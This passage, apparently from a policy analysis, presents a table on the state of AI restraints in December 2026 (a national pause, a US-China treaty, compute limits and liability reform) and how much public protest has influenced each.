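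The table sets out how each restraint stood in December 2026. The last column is a rough judgement based on the order of events.

| | Who must agree | What protest can supply | What exists so far | Weaker substitute | Influence of protest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National pause | Congress and the president | Attention, votes and sponsors | A bill in committee | A company's voluntary delay | Small |
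| Treaty | At least the United States and China | Pressure on elected governments, but hardly any on China's | Regular talks and an incident channel | A dialogue without limits | Close to none |
| Compute limits | Councils for building sites, and legislators for training caps | Local votes, objections and allies | Many local moratoria, one statewide moratorium and no training cap | A reporting rule | Large on local moratoria, very small on total computing |
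| Liability reform | Legislators and judges | Plaintiffs, witnesses and public anger | Lawsuits, settlements and some protections for minors | A private settlement | Small beside that of the lawsuits |
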